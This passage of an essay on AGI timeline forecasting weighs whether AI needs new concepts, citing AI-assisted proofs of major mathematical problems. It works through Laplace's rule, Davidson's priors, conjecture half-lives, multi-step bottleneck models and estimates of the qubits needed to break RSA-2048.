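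A commenter under the dialogue named a gap that has since narrowed a lot. He thought the strongest objection to short timelines was that language models were bad at getting things done, and he mentioned a model that had made terrible decisions while running a vending machine business. He said he would change his mind if models could do realistic programming tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering) reports that models can often complete enormous software projects, provided the results are easy to check and the work doesn't need many new ideas. Given that qualification, the result doesn't narrow the gap Benson-Tilsen described.

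### Theorems without new concepts

Mathematics in 2026 gives the best test so far, because AI seemed likely to need the disputed ability to prove hard theorems. Demski had predicted that as models got better at proving theorems, they would eventually have to invent new abstractions while working on a problem. The mathematician Terence Tao described a different obstacle to Quanta Magazine in the spring. He said people can plan a long route up a mountain, whereas current AIs are like jumping robots that can sometimes get to the top of a wall no human could climb. He said the robots were "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math".

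That September, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, according to Kakaes in *Transformation*. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Both are among the hardest problems in mathematics, so either the models had learned to plan long arguments and invent abstractions, or such problems could be solved without those abilities.

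The form of the Riemann proof suggests that a good part of the answer is the second. The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), no human has read it all. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). He thought the lesson was that mathematicians still lack the right concepts.

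Human mathematicians often look first for definitions that will make a proof easy. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls that one of his best theorems was "shockingly easy to prove" once he had the preliminaries right, and that the hard part was finding the definitions. A very long proof can make such definitions unnecessary, much as Deep Blue played chess without needing judgement.

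Some statistical evidence also suggests that OpenAI's model wrote its Lean proofs without inventing many useful abstractions. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. If a proof repeats a step, its writer can shorten it by proving the step once and reusing it. Mathlib's proofs achieved 73% of the shortening possible this way, and OpenAI's only 31%. Among proofs that didn't use automatic tools, the figures were 86% and 55%. Intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs larger, compared with 13% of mathlib's. This evidence is limited, because people edit mathlib so that others can reuse its parts, and a reusable step is much smaller than a new concept.

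The models also seem to prove even ancient theorems differently from people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results they cite, and found that proofs from separate AI runs resembled one another nearly twice as closely as they resembled the human proofs.

Some results look more like discovery. Five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for certain complicated structures in the ways to shuffle a deck of cards. When they studied the program it produced, they found that the structures formed high-dimensional cubes, which nobody had asked for or expected. One of the five told Quanta Magazine that a human who had thought like this would be "extremely creative". But the humans recognised the cubes, and a cube isn't a new concept. Ravi Vakil got the key idea for a general theorem from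 an AI's proof of a simpler case. He couldn't decide whether the idea was his or the model's, and it's hard to see how anyone else could.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, offered a good standard for the disputed ability in February, when he also said he expected to lose a bet he had made against AI mathematics. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him asking whether a language model could invent the scheme, the concept on which Alexander Grothendieck rebuilt algebraic geometry around 1960. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) gives Alan Turing's 1936 paper as another example of this kind of invention. Before he could prove anything, Turing had to notice that a clerk following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object. Neither the Riemann proof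 nor the Navier–Stokes proof is known to contain a new concept of this kind, but much of the Riemann proof is still unread, so somebody may yet find one there.

Benson-Tilsen's prediction about concepts has survived for now, and he hasn't changed his standard to save it, since in 2025 he named concepts, not theorems. His point about data also still holds, because these models train on far more text than anyone could read. But AI proved the Riemann hypothesis despite both gaps. Anyone who had argued that a proof was far off because AI couldn't form concepts would have been wrong about the date, even if AI really couldn't form them. Inferring from the proof that the model must have formed new concepts, as Demski's prediction suggests, would repeat the assumption people once made about chess.

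The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight, so AI hasn't supplied one. Mathematicians may well want insight more than they want theorems. But this argument makes understanding necessary by changing what counts as a proof, and the Riemann hypothesis is still true.

People helped make this workaround possible. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) distinguishes building theories from solving problems, and points out that AI's success at solving problems depends on theories that people spent centuries organizing. The models also had a proof checker, Lean, that could reject any number of bad attempts, which is very close to Demski's whack-a-mole with unlimited retries. Demski had complained in 2025 that models' proofs looked plausible but often hid a basic error, such as assuming what they were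 meant to prove. Lean catches such errors automatically, so a model can keep trying until a proof passes.

AI may get better at the later work too. Within days of the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Riemann proof in about 300,000 lines, roughly 58 times shorter than the original, according to McBurnett. Another mathematician had Claude draft a readable 73-page account, though it assumes some steps without proof. If mathematicians eventually find good definitions in this material, they will, like Vakil, have trouble saying whose they are.

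### Does AI research need new concepts?

The task that matters most for timelines is AI research itself. It resembles mathematics in one way, since researchers can often run an experiment and see whether a score goes up. But big experiments are slow and expensive, and nobody has a checker to confirm that a system is a step towards AGI.

Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI would speed up the research that leads to AGI, but probably not by much more than a factor of two. He said the ideas that matter are the kind that most people never have and a genius has several times in a lifetime, and that having ten times as much free time doesn't produce ten times as many. Demski thought that AI research had lacked people to carry out ideas more than it had lacked ideas. A professor's vision might take several generations of students thirty years to build. If AI cut that to a few weeks, people could try all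 the neglected ideas and combine the good ones, and faster results would lead them to better ideas.

Much of this disagreement depends on the share of research time that goes into having ideas. Suppose AI makes everything else ten times faster but doesn't speed up having ideas. If ideas take 20% of the time, research goes about 3.6 times faster, but if they take 70%, only about 1.4 times faster. If they take half, research can never go more than twice as fast, however good AI gets at the rest. Demski would object that the share isn't fixed, because quick feedback makes ideas come sooner.

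The evidence from 2026 fits neither of them neatly. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at public discoveries up to August. AI had sharply accelerated the discovery of security flaws in software, and mathematical results were coming somewhat faster. Improvements to algorithms, the closest of these to AI research, showed no dramatic change. METR warned that companies might be making discoveries they don't disclose, and later estimated from Anthropic's internal data that progress there had roughly doubled.

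That is also Benson-Tilsen's limit, but it doesn't test his claim. He had said he wasn't talking about how fast companies could do "whatever they're currently doing", because he didn't expect it to lead to AGI. If he is right, the doubling has little to do with when AGI arrives. Demski could reply that the same companies would also be quicker to try something else. But he conceded that AI wouldn't set off a wave of innovation if it had no creativity at all. His second reply therefore still depends on AI having at least a little of the ability that Benson-Tilsen says is missing.

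## Estimating how long unknown steps take

If AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, its arrival date depends on how long people take to find them. Forecasters can't examine those ideas in advance, so they rely on what they can measure, such as how long people have already tried and failed, or how long similar searches took.

### Learning from failure alone

Someone who throws a die without knowing how many faces it has learns a little about the odds each time they fail to roll a given number. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much, by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning works for a technology that has failed to arrive every year so far.

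Suppose every year has the same chance p of success, and the forecaster treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p, this chance is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing 1/(n + 2) by 1/(n + 1) gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is the chance that another failure follows the first n. So after n failures, the chance of success next year is 1/(n + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession.

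People usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By the end of 2020, researchers had spent 64 years without building AGI, so Laplace's rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021. The chance of sixteen more years without AGI was 65/81, which left a 20% chance that it would be built by the end of 2036.

Laplace's rule gives absurd answers for 1956. With no failures yet, it puts the chance of AGI at 1 in 2 in the first year and 10/11, or 91%, within ten years. People in 1956 already knew that ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year, but the rule leaves this out because it starts from complete ignorance about p, the chance of success in a given year.

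The early answers also depend on how the forecaster divides time into trials. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%, and if each trial is two years, it falls to 83%. After a long record of failure, the choice hardly matters, and all three give about 20% for 2021 to 2036. But the early optimism still has some effect, because someone who starts with more sensible odds for 1956 ends up with lower odds of AGI by 2036.

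### Davidson's repair

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), kept Laplace's method but changed its starting assumptions. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only once a year how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI had arrived, and he asked what that person should believe.

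Laplace's rule works as if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure before the real trials began. After n real failures, the record holds one success in n + 2 trials, so the chance of success next time is 1/(n + 2). Davidson let the forecaster choose a different imaginary record, which left four things to decide:

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the very first trial succeeds.
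- The number of virtual successes is how many successes the imaginary record contains. The more it contains, the less each real failure changes the forecast.
- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- The definition of a trial could be a year, or a certain amount of research or computing.

Davidson's central choices were a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success, a start in 1956 and one trial a year. This amounts to starting with an imaginary record of one success in 300 trials, so after n real failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + n). More generally, if the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1.

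After 64 failed years, the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/364. The chance of failing every year from 2021 to 2036 was 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves 363/379, or 95.8%. So the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 4.2%, about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, gives 4% as the first-trial probability, but in the report 4% is the chance of AGI by 2036.

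Two of the four choices made little difference. Halving the virtual successes lowered the result from 4.2% to 3.6%, and moving the start date to 2000 raised it to 4.8%. Davidson also tested a start date of 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, and still got about 3% after giving less weight to centuries in which technology hardly changed.

The first-trial probability mattered much more. Setting it to 1/100 gave an 8.9% chance by 2036, while 1/1,000 gave 1.5%. Davidson estimated this probability from four reference classes, which are sets of past cases used to estimate a rate.

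| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson thought it was |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | at least 1/3,000, perhaps 1/300 or even 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
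| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | Least |

Davidson listed eleven successful research efforts for the class he trusted most, and they took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so he assumed only a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years, which corresponds to a 1/300 chance in the first year. He thought all these arguments were fairly weak, and that a reasonable person could disagree with his numbers by a factor of three or more.

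The model helps judge the missing-method argument because it separates a forecaster's initial beliefs from the effect of later failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the first sixteen years of research was 5.1%. After 64 years of failure, the chance for the next sixteen was 4.2%, so the 64 years without AGI lowered the forecast by less than a percentage point. Anyone who had expected to wait centuries would hardly be surprised by those 64 years, and so would learn little from them.

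This model gives Bouchard's 0.1% over seven years only if the first-trial probability is about 1/6,900. That means believing in 1956 that AGI had a 50% chance of taking more than 6,900 years. Bouchard had other reasons for the low figure, mainly the weaknesses of LLMs, which the model leaves out. But the fact that nobody has built AGI yet can't alone justify a figure that low.

### What counts as a trial

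Counting each year as one trial gives a year in which a few dozen people work on AI the same weight as a year in which many thousands do, so Davidson tried two other definitions. In one, a trial was a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers had ever done. Doubling that total takes about 70 trials, whether from a hundred years of work to two hundred or from one million to two million. He estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by 11% a year, against about 4% for American research as a whole, so trials in AI were happening about two and a half times as often as in a typical field.

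Under the other definition, a trial was a 1% increase in the most computing anyone had used to develop an AI system. Computing was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it, so a large number of trials would take place by 2036.

| One trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 25% |

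These are chances of AGI by 2036. The computing figures are higher partly because Davidson gave half the weight to versions that count failures only from a recent date. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, that estimate would fall to 4.6%.

AGI did not arrive by then, but the 4.6% now looks more like a record of how people could reason in 2021 than a forecast to use today. Some of its inputs were soon out of date. For the computing version, Davidson cautiously assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, but Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that.

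Davidson also deliberately ignored what AI systems could do. He expected that evidence to lower the chance of AGI in the next few years, and cited scientific research and running a company as tasks on which AI was not close to matching people. By late 2026 AI was proving famous theorems and, by METR's estimate, had helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. A forecaster who counts only years without AGI is ignoring the best evidence available.

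A more basic objection is that the idea of a first trial means very little. Nobody in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, however many years they spent on it. In the early nineteenth century Humphry Davy made a strip of metal glow with a battery, but a bulb that people would buy also needed better vacuum pumps and a longer-lasting filament. The chance of success was zero for most of history and then rose steeply. A forecaster who assumed the same chance of success every year would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the early failures, which were evidence only that inventors lacked the parts.

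A model that assumes a constant chance of success per trial may fit the last part of a search fairly well but the whole search badly. When Edison's laboratory tested thousands of plant materials as filaments, any of them might have worked, but nearly everything else was already in place.

Davidson anticipated much of this and built another version of his model in which AGI needs several separate achievements, so success is very unlikely in the early years and becomes more likely later. With the chance of AGI in the first hundred years held at 25%, the chance by 2036 is 4.2% if one achievement is needed, 5.4% if two are, and 6.9% if a hundred are. These figures are close together because the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing, and after 64 years it may be only one. This calculation works well for a forecaster who can't see how much progress has been made, but one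 who can see that several achievements are missing needs a different calculation.

### How long mathematicians took

Of Davidson's reference classes, the resolution of mathematical conjectures had the best data, though he found it the least informative about AGI. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but haven't proved. Asya Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the research group AI Impacts collected the data. In 2014 the group listed the conjectures it found on Wikipedia, along with when each was proposed and, if it had been settled, when. It updated the list in 2020.

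Averaging the waits for only the solved conjectures would have given too short a time, because it would leave out the conjectures still open. The group included these by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics. At each age, it compares the number of conjectures solved at that age with the number still open just before. A conjecture proposed in 1950 and still open in 2020 counts as open for 70 years and then drops out of the calculation. If 100 conjectures reach the age of 50 and mathematicians solve five of them in the next ten years, 95% remain open through that decade. Multiplying the percentages for each period up to a given age gives the share still open at that age.

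The result closely matched an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being solved in any given year (1 − 2^(−1/117)) and roughly a 6% chance in any ten years.

On an exponential curve, a conjecture that has been open for two centuries is as likely to be resolved next year as one proposed last week. Under Laplace's rule, by contrast, each failure lowers the chance. The chance may have stayed constant because two effects roughly cancelled. The conjectures that stay open longest tend to be the hardest, but mathematicians have also become more numerous and gained better methods.

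Bergal warned that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, which would make the half-life look too short. They may also remember the hardest ones best, which would make it look too long. The last hundred years of the curve are based on few data points. A half-life of 80 or 200 years would therefore not be very surprising, but on this evidence an average notable conjecture was very unlikely to be solved in any particular year.

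### When several steps remain

A conjecture is a single problem, but AGI may have several bottlenecks, meaning steps that people can't bypass. Suppose each bottleneck takes ten years on average, with a constant hazard rate, and nobody can start on one until the previous one is done. Then people will complete an average of one in ten years. They have a 37% chance of completing none, a 37% chance of completing exactly one, an 18% chance of exactly two, and an 8% chance of three or more.

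| Steps remaining | Chance of finishing within ten years, if each takes ten years on average | If each takes five years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% |

The chance of early success falls quickly as the number of steps grows. Three steps that together take thirty years on average will all finish within ten years only about one time in twelve. This is the best argument for long timelines that doesn't require knowing what the missing ideas are.

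The same table shows how much the forecast depends on speed. Working twice as fast makes early success 1.4 times as likely with one step left, but four times as likely with three. With ten steps left, the chance of finishing within ten years is about one in nine million if each step takes ten years on average, and 54% if each takes one year. A forecaster should not quote the one in nine million without being certain of the slower speed, because even someone who is 99% sure of it, and gives a 1% chance to the faster one, has to put the overall chance at about 0.5%.

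The total time also depends on whether people can work on the steps in parallel. If separate teams can tackle three ten-year steps at once, the chance that all of them succeed within ten years is 63% × 63% × 63%, or 25%, instead of 8%. Davidson made a similar calculation using Laplace's rule. If one part of AGI was still missing after 64 years of trying, he put the chance of finding it by 2036 at 20%. The chance of finding every missing part fell to 4% for two independent parts and 0.8% for three.

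Multiplying together the chances of finishing each step early assumes that the steps are independent. If researchers had already finished 997 of 1,000 steps, the calculation would still treat the last three as very hard, because it ignores the evidence from the ones that went well. In practice the steps share tools and people, so something that speeds up one will probably speed up others. That makes finishing them all early more likely than the multiplication suggests.

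### When nobody knows how many steps remain

Benson-Tilsen thinks that AGI still needs several ideas, but nobody knows how many. Using a single middle guess can understate the chance of finishing soon. If exactly three steps remain and each takes ten years on average, the chance of finishing within ten years is 8%. If any number of steps from one to five is equally likely, the average is still three, but the chance rises to 20%.

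| Steps remaining | Chance of finishing within ten years | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 12.6 points |
| 2 | 26% | 5.3 points |
| 3 | 8% | 1.6 points |
| 4 | 1.9% | 0.4 points |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.1 points |

Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from the possibility that only one step remains. To keep the ten-year chance below 1%, the forecaster would need to be more than 98% sure that at least two steps remain, even if we ignore the chance of finishing two in that time. Very few people who say that "several breakthroughs" are missing could justify being that sure.

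Uncertainty about the number of steps also changes how a forecaster should update after years without AGI. If ten years pass without AGI and the forecaster can't tell whether anyone completed a step, the chance of AGI in the following ten years rises from 20% to 24%. The delay suggests that there were more steps than the forecaster hoped, but people have also had ten years to complete some of them.

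### Two Millennium problems in one year

All these figures depend on the average time per step. A forecaster who takes that average from past cases assumes that people will keep working at the same speed. That assumption can be very wrong, as mathematicians found in 2026.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous problems, called the Millennium Prize Problems. At the rate from the conjecture study, about one of the seven should have been solved in the next 25 years. Exactly one was, when Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in papers he posted in 2002 and 2003. So by January 2026 the rate had matched the results on these problems. At that rate, each of the six still open had about a 0.6% chance of being solved that year.

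In September, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

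Checking the proof was quick too. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof the next day, whereas experts took about three years to confirm that Perelman's argument was complete. By then, dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code. Two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted it.

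If each of six problems has a 0.6% chance of being solved in a given year, the chance that two or more are solved in the same year is about 1 in 2,000. That figure slightly overstates the evidence against the old rate, because people would have noticed such a coincidence in any year since 2000. At the old rate, the chance of at least one such year by the end of 2026 was about 1 in 70. Even so, a change in the rate is a much better explanation than luck.

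Even a forecaster who was very sceptical about AI could have reached that conclusion. Suppose that in January the forecaster gave only a 1% chance that AI had raised each problem's yearly chance of being solved to 20%, and a 99% chance that the old rate still held. At the higher rate, two or more of the six would be solved in a given year 34% of the time. That makes the events of 2026 about 670 times as likely as at the old rate. By Bayes's rule, the forecaster's 1% should rise to about 87%.

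### Why the old rate stopped working

The figure of 0.6% a year depends on the people who were trying to prove the conjectures and the tools they had, as well as on the conjectures themselves. If useful work on each problem increases and the hazard rate rises in proportion, the forecast changes as follows.

| Useful work per year, compared with the past | Chance that one problem falls in a year | Chance that two or more of six fall |
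|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| 10 times | 6% | 4% |
| 100 times | 45% | 83% |

Assuming that progress is proportional to work overstates how much extra work helps. Ten groups that all try the same idea achieve little more than one, and extra work may be useless until somebody finds a missing concept. But the table shows why a yearly rate of progress can suddenly become wrong after being accurate for decades. Copies of an AI model can multiply the work on a problem within months, while training more mathematicians takes years.

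The two proofs took more than running a model on everything and waiting. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Kakaes's contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Many of those results are surely less important than a Millennium problem, so they are weak evidence of how fast the hardest problems will be solved. But they suggest that the change affected far more of mathematics than two famous cases.

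The Riemann proof also supports the complaint that early trials are not like later ones. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If so, someone attempting it in 1860 had almost no chance, and the long run of early failures was very weak evidence about 2026. Laplace's rule, counting from 1859, gave the hypothesis a 1 in 168 chance, also about 0.6%, of being proved in 2026. The two methods agreed closely, but both were badly misleading.

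Applying the new speed directly to AGI would be a mistake, because AI research has no equivalent of a proof checker. New tools can make one kind of step much faster while leaving another almost as slow as before.

Mathematics doesn't have a reliable new rate yet either. Suppose a forecaster treats each open problem in each year as one trial. Counting from the start of 2026, there have been six trials and two successes, so Laplace's rule gives each remaining problem a 3 in 8 chance of being solved next year. Counting from 2001 instead gives about 1 in 40. The start date hardly mattered in Davidson's central estimate, but here it changes the answer fifteenfold, because the forecaster has to decide whether the mathematicians working on these problems in 2026, and their tools, are still the same as in 2001.

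## When a missing method does tell us about timing

Mathematics could speed up suddenly in 2026 partly because nobody has to build anything once a proof is finished. With a new drug or power station, other people still have to test or build it after somebody finds the method, and some of that work takes a minimum amount of time. If nobody has found the method yet, a forecaster who knows that minimum can rule out any date closer than that.

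### Work that has to follow the discovery

Moderna and American government scientists settled on the design of their Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, on 18 December. Volunteers in the final trial had two injections four weeks apart, and the regulators wanted at least two months of safety data after the second injection for half of them, so the trial had to take about three months even with unlimited money. The day before the scientists had a design, the lack of a vaccine was therefore very good evidence that none would be authorised by the spring.

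But a forecaster could easily have set the minimum too high. Before 2020, the fastest development of a new vaccine had taken about four years, for mumps, and ten years was more usual. Developers spent most of that time raising money, finding volunteers and finishing one stage before starting the next. In 2020 governments paid companies to overlap the stages and to make millions of doses before anyone knew whether they worked. The usual time for a piece of work is therefore a poor guide to the minimum.

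The vaccine factories also show that people can do some of the work early. Alexander made the same argument about the computing power AI companies have already built up.

### How many qubits it takes to break RSA-2048

Sometimes people can measure how much is missing. RSA-2048, an encryption standard that protects much of what people do online, relies on a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Anyone who could work out the primes could break the encryption. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could find the primes quickly. So people have had the method for 32 years, but they still lack a big enough machine.

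The size of a quantum computer is usually given in qubits, its basic units of information. Physical qubits make so many errors that hundreds or thousands of them have to work together as one reliable "logical" qubit. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) cut the estimate to less than a million, with a running time of under a week, without assuming better hardware. Both papers assume a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours and one operation in a thousand goes wrong.

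Much of the saving came from better arithmetic. People had widely assumed that factoring an n-bit number took at least n logical qubits, because the computer had to hold numbers of that length. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher reduced the requirement to slightly more than half of n by splitting the calculation into many small ones and keeping only an approximate answer. But their version needed about 2 trillion of the most demanding operations, compared with 3 billion in the 2019 design. Gidney cut the 2 trillion to 6.5 billion.

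He then added up the physical qubits. The design has 1,280 mostly idle logical qubits, which he could pack densely at 430 physical qubits each. Another 131 are in active use and need 1,352 each. The computing area takes about 170,000 more. The total is 897,864, which he rounded up to a million.

The largest general-purpose quantum computers had only about 1,100 to 1,200 physical qubits in April 2026, according to Network World (2026). The Quantum Insider's *Caltech Team Sets Record with 6,100-Qubit Array* (2025) describes a larger array of atoms held by lasers, but the team had yet to run full computations on it. Going from IBM's 1,121 qubits to a million would take about ten doublings, or about twenty years if the largest machine doubled in size every two years. But if the number of qubits required also kept falling as fast as it did from 2019 to 2025, the largest machine would have enough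 in about eight years. A forecaster who assumes that only the machines will improve can easily predict a date more than ten years too late.

Gidney did not expect the requirement to keep falling like that. He wrote that he could "see no way" to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without different hardware assumptions. He knows the problem as well as anyone, and this missing-method statement has held up so far. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) used the same hardware model and reduced the running time to 2.7 days, but still needed nearly a million qubits.

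Other researchers changed the hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) connects each qubit to up to ten others, which allows more efficient error correction. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses atoms that lasers can move around, and estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take roughly 67,000 to 102,000 of them, depending on how much of the work happens in parallel. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a kind of qubit that rarely suffers one of the two main types of error.

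| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Simple grid |
| Gidney, May 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | Simple grid |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month | More connections |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.1 days | Cat qubits |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | under 1 million | 2.7 days | Simple grid |

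Anyone who took Gidney to mean that a design with 100,000 qubits was far off would have been wrong within nine months. He had stated which assumptions he was holding fixed, but people often leave those out when they repeat an expert's "I see no way".

The lower figures depend partly on other capabilities that nobody has demonstrated. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper that Gidney also worked on, points out that nobody has shown even seven long-range connections per qubit in a superconducting device, and Pinnacle needs ten. The cat qubits would have to go about a hundred years between errors of the rare type, far longer than anyone has measured. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the machine would need about 45,000 cat qubits if they went only an hour between such errors. Even that is well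 below the 350,000 that the company behind this estimate was quoting in 2023, as Farkas (2026) notes in *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*.

Gidney's figure may be too low for real machines, because it assumes a perfect grid and real chips have defective qubits (Ivezic 2026, *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*). The number of qubits is also only one measure of the gap, since a machine has to keep them working together for days. The largest number anyone has factored by running Shor's method on real hardware is 21, according to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks the subject.

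Outsiders may also find the gap harder to measure in future. Babbush and colleagues found a way to break another common kind of encryption with fewer resources, but they kept the design secret so that attackers couldn't use it. They published only the resources it needs and a mathematical proof that they had it. AI is also speeding up this research. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used a language model to guide the search for more efficient circuits.

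Even so, this is a far better basis for a forecast than anything available for AGI. Researchers can say how many qubits they need because they have a design, but nobody can say how much of anything AGI still needs without a design for it. Gidney still wants vulnerable encryption phased out after 2030 because, as he wrote, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow," and not because he expects a big enough quantum computer by then.

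### A search that should have found it

RSA-2048 also depends on a method that really is missing. Mathematicians have been looking since the 1970s for a fast way to factor such large numbers on an ordinary computer, but nobody knows one, and everyone who uses a bank's website relies on that for security.

How much a failed search should change a forecast depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose there is an even chance that a method lies within easy reach, and that a search would find it there 80% of the time. In a hundred such cases, the method is within easy reach in fifty, and the search misses it in ten of those. The search also fails in the other fifty, where there is nothing nearby to find. So after a failed search, the method is within easy reach in ten cases out of sixty, or about 17%.

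If a second search that is equally good and independent also fails, the chance falls to 4%. But if the second team only looks where the first team did, the chance stays at 17%. So the variety of the searches matters more than the number of people searching.

The search for a fast way to factor numbers has been fairly good, since mathematicians have tried several approaches over decades. Recent progress has mostly come from running known methods on better machines. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor an 896-bit number, the second record in 16 days. *Is RSA broken?* attributes the year's records to faster engineering and estimates that RSA-2048 is still about 35 billion times harder to factor with the same method.

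There are two reasons for caution. First, somebody could succeed and keep it secret. A mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ invented the RSA system in 1973, four years before the academics it is named after, and the public didn't learn of this until 1997. Second, people search badly for things they believe don't exist. If nearly everyone assumes that factoring takes at least n logical qubits, few will spend years looking for a way to use fewer.

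The 17% also applies only to methods that the people who searched could have found easily with the tools they had. If the method is harder to find than that, the 17% doesn't indicate how far away it is. When the tools improve, as they did for mathematicians in 2026, more methods become easy to find and somebody has to search again.

### Ideas that depend on earlier ideas

Some discoveries have to wait for others. In the mid-1980s, the mathematician Gerhard Frey suggested that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a separate conjecture about elliptic curves. Ken Ribet proved him right in 1986, and Andrew Wiles started work on the conjecture as soon as he heard, finishing in 1994. A thousand extra mathematicians in 1960 couldn't have divided up this work, because nobody knew then that the conjecture had anything to do with Fermat's Last Theorem.

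Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI is like this. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he writes that people will first make AGI by combining a set of "significant ideas" about intelligence, such as search, probability distributions and gradient descent (adjusting a neural network in small steps to reduce its errors). He believes that a few exceptional thinkers produce most of these ideas, and that many of them can't come until others have. He also thinks people still lack some of the ideas AGI needs, though he doesn't hold this "super strongly".

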